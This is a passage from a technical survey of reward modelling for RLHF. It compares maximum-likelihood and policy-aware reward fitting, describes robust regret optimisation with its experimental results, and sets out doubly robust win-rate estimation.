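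$$\frac{0.8+10\times0.1}{11}\approx0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.3+10\times0.9}{11}\approx0.85,$$

so the worse program appears better. A single irrelevant bit is enough to reverse the order. If the developer fits the same model to the success bit alone, maximum likelihood recovers 80% and 30% and selects the better program.

The Bradley-Terry loss already has this narrow target, because it trains the model only to predict which response wins. The proposition is more relevant to judges trained by likelihood to reproduce a long critique followed by a short verdict, but it concerns models of program execution, so it applies to these judges only by analogy.

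Lee and colleagues also prove a result that supports using maximum likelihood to pick the winner of a pair. If a model's cross-entropy in predicting the winner exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$, its accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible. An excess of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Their model, trained with cross-entropy loss on 5,000 pairs of programs, picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models used as judges.

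A reward model can predict winners accurately and still favor a program with a lower average score. In one example, the first program always scores 0.6, and the second scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A model trained perfectly to predict winners would choose the second program.

### Practical costs of policy-aware training

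Differentiating through a policy optimiser requires much more computation than fitting comparisons. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over many steps. The method it improves on solves a system of equations with one row for every state-action pair, which is 10,000 rows for 1,000 states and 10 actions. The new method needs one row per state, and a further approximation groups similar states together. In a language model every partial response is a separate state, so neither system would be feasible without heavy approximation.

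They also describe the same flat regions and jumps as in the SPO loss. With no KL penalty, regret changes only when a different policy becomes optimal, so its gradient is usually zero. To address this, they average the solutions of several randomly altered problems, which reduced the jumps in their experiments but does not guarantee a smooth loss.

A policy-aware reward also depends on the $\beta$ and optimiser the developer will use. In the earlier example, a reward tuned for $\beta = 1$ performed badly at $\beta = 0.1$. If the developer instead samples four responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the ranking of the responses affects the result. In the three-response example, every negative $w$ then gives an expected true reward of 0.17, so tuning $w$ to exactly −0.33 adds no benefit.

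When the reward class is wrong, the set of prompts affects both the maximum-likelihood and policy-aware fits, since a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. In policy-aware training, how much each prompt's errors matter also depends on the policy's responses to it, which is another reason a policy-aware reward is hard to reuse for other policies.

Finally, developers can test maximum-likelihood reward models with fewer labels, because one set of held-out comparisons works for any number of models. To test policy-aware rewards directly, they have to train a policy on each and collect new labels on its responses. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes 2,500 comparisons, so testing 20 candidates would take 50,000 labels. As the experiments above showed, held-out accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy quality, but it can still reveal coding errors, overfitting and reward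 models that have learned almost nothing.

### Robust regret in the policy step

A developer can keep the maximum-likelihood reward and allow for its errors when training the policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set $\mathcal U_\delta$ of plausible rewards:

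$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal U_\delta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\Big].$$

The full method lets rewards vary across users and limits the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and the fitted reward. This distance is the smallest average change that would turn one into the other. Because only the average reward affects the objective, $\mathcal U_\delta$ contains, for each prompt, all rewards whose errors sum to at most $\delta$ over the possible responses.

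The worst error is easy to find. Suppose the fitted reward underrates response $i$ by the full $\delta$. The best policy would then always give $i$ and earn $\hat r_i + \delta$, while the current policy would earn $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + \delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r],$$

which is large when the policy neglects a response with a high score.

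Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta = 1$. Always giving the first has a worst-case regret of 0.8, because the second might actually be better. The optimal policy gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, which reduces the worst-case regret to 0.48. A more familiar robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, would give each of the first two responses half the time, even though the reward model prefers the first.

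The method adds a bonus to the scores of high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, then uses GRPO as usual. It has no KL penalty, but $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The theory also has no reference policy, so a very large $\delta$ would make every possible string of text equally likely. In practice, the algorithm estimates the bonus only from responses the policy has sampled.

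Wang and colleagues bound the regret by $2\varepsilon$ times a coverage coefficient, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the average reward error. The result compares the policy only with others within a limited distance of the reference, and it assumes that the true reward is among the plausible ones. For robust regret, the coefficient measures how much the best policy differs from other plausible policies, relative to the coverage of the data. For worst-case reward, it measures how often the best policy gives poorly covered responses. The coefficient for robust regret is often smaller, though not always, because responses that both policies give equally often cancel.

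They also prove that robust regret gives at least as much true reward as the worst-case method when the fitted reward ranks every response correctly. But in that case, a policy that always gave the top-scoring response would do even better.

In the experiments, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from a proxy reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the largest improvement in gold reward during training, averaged over five runs.

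| Method | Peak improvement in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Reward ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The gain over GRPO is 13%. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune the other settings, so a developer would need a comparable source of accurate judgements. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, reached 1.17, less than ordinary GRPO.

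### Doubly robust correction

Doubly robust alignment, an approach from 2025, uses a standard statistical correction to estimate how often a policy would beat the reference. A developer could estimate this win rate from a fitted preference model $g(y,y')$, but the model may be wrong. Reweighting recorded labels avoids the model but needs the probabilities with which the reference policy gave the responses. The doubly robust estimate combines them:

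$$\hat W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(y,y')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\big(\ell - g(y,y')\big)\right].$$

Here both responses in each recorded pair come independently from the reference policy, $\ell$ is 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the developer's estimate of the reference policy. Taking expectations, the error of the estimate is

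$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)\big(p^*(y\succ y')-g(y,y')\big)\right].$$

The product is zero if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is correct. A developer who sampled the responses from a known model already has the correct reference policy. If the source model is unknown, as with the Anthropic dialogues mentioned earlier, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a guess.

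In the misspecified three-response example, the maximum-likelihood reward predicts that its induced policy will beat the reference policy in 57% of comparisons, but the true rate is 44%. Labels on fresh pairs from the reference policy would correct the estimate and show that training had made the policy worse. The developer could also train the policy to maximise the corrected win rate, minus a KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$, that policy gives the best response 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward.

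The ratios again limit how far the policy can move. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the average squared ratio at a divergence of $k$ is $e^{2k}$. This is about 400 at a divergence of 3, and would be more than $10^{26}$ at the divergences above 30 in Wang and colleagues' runs. A developer would have to cap the ratios at such large divergences, which moves the estimate back towards the preference model's uncorrected prediction.
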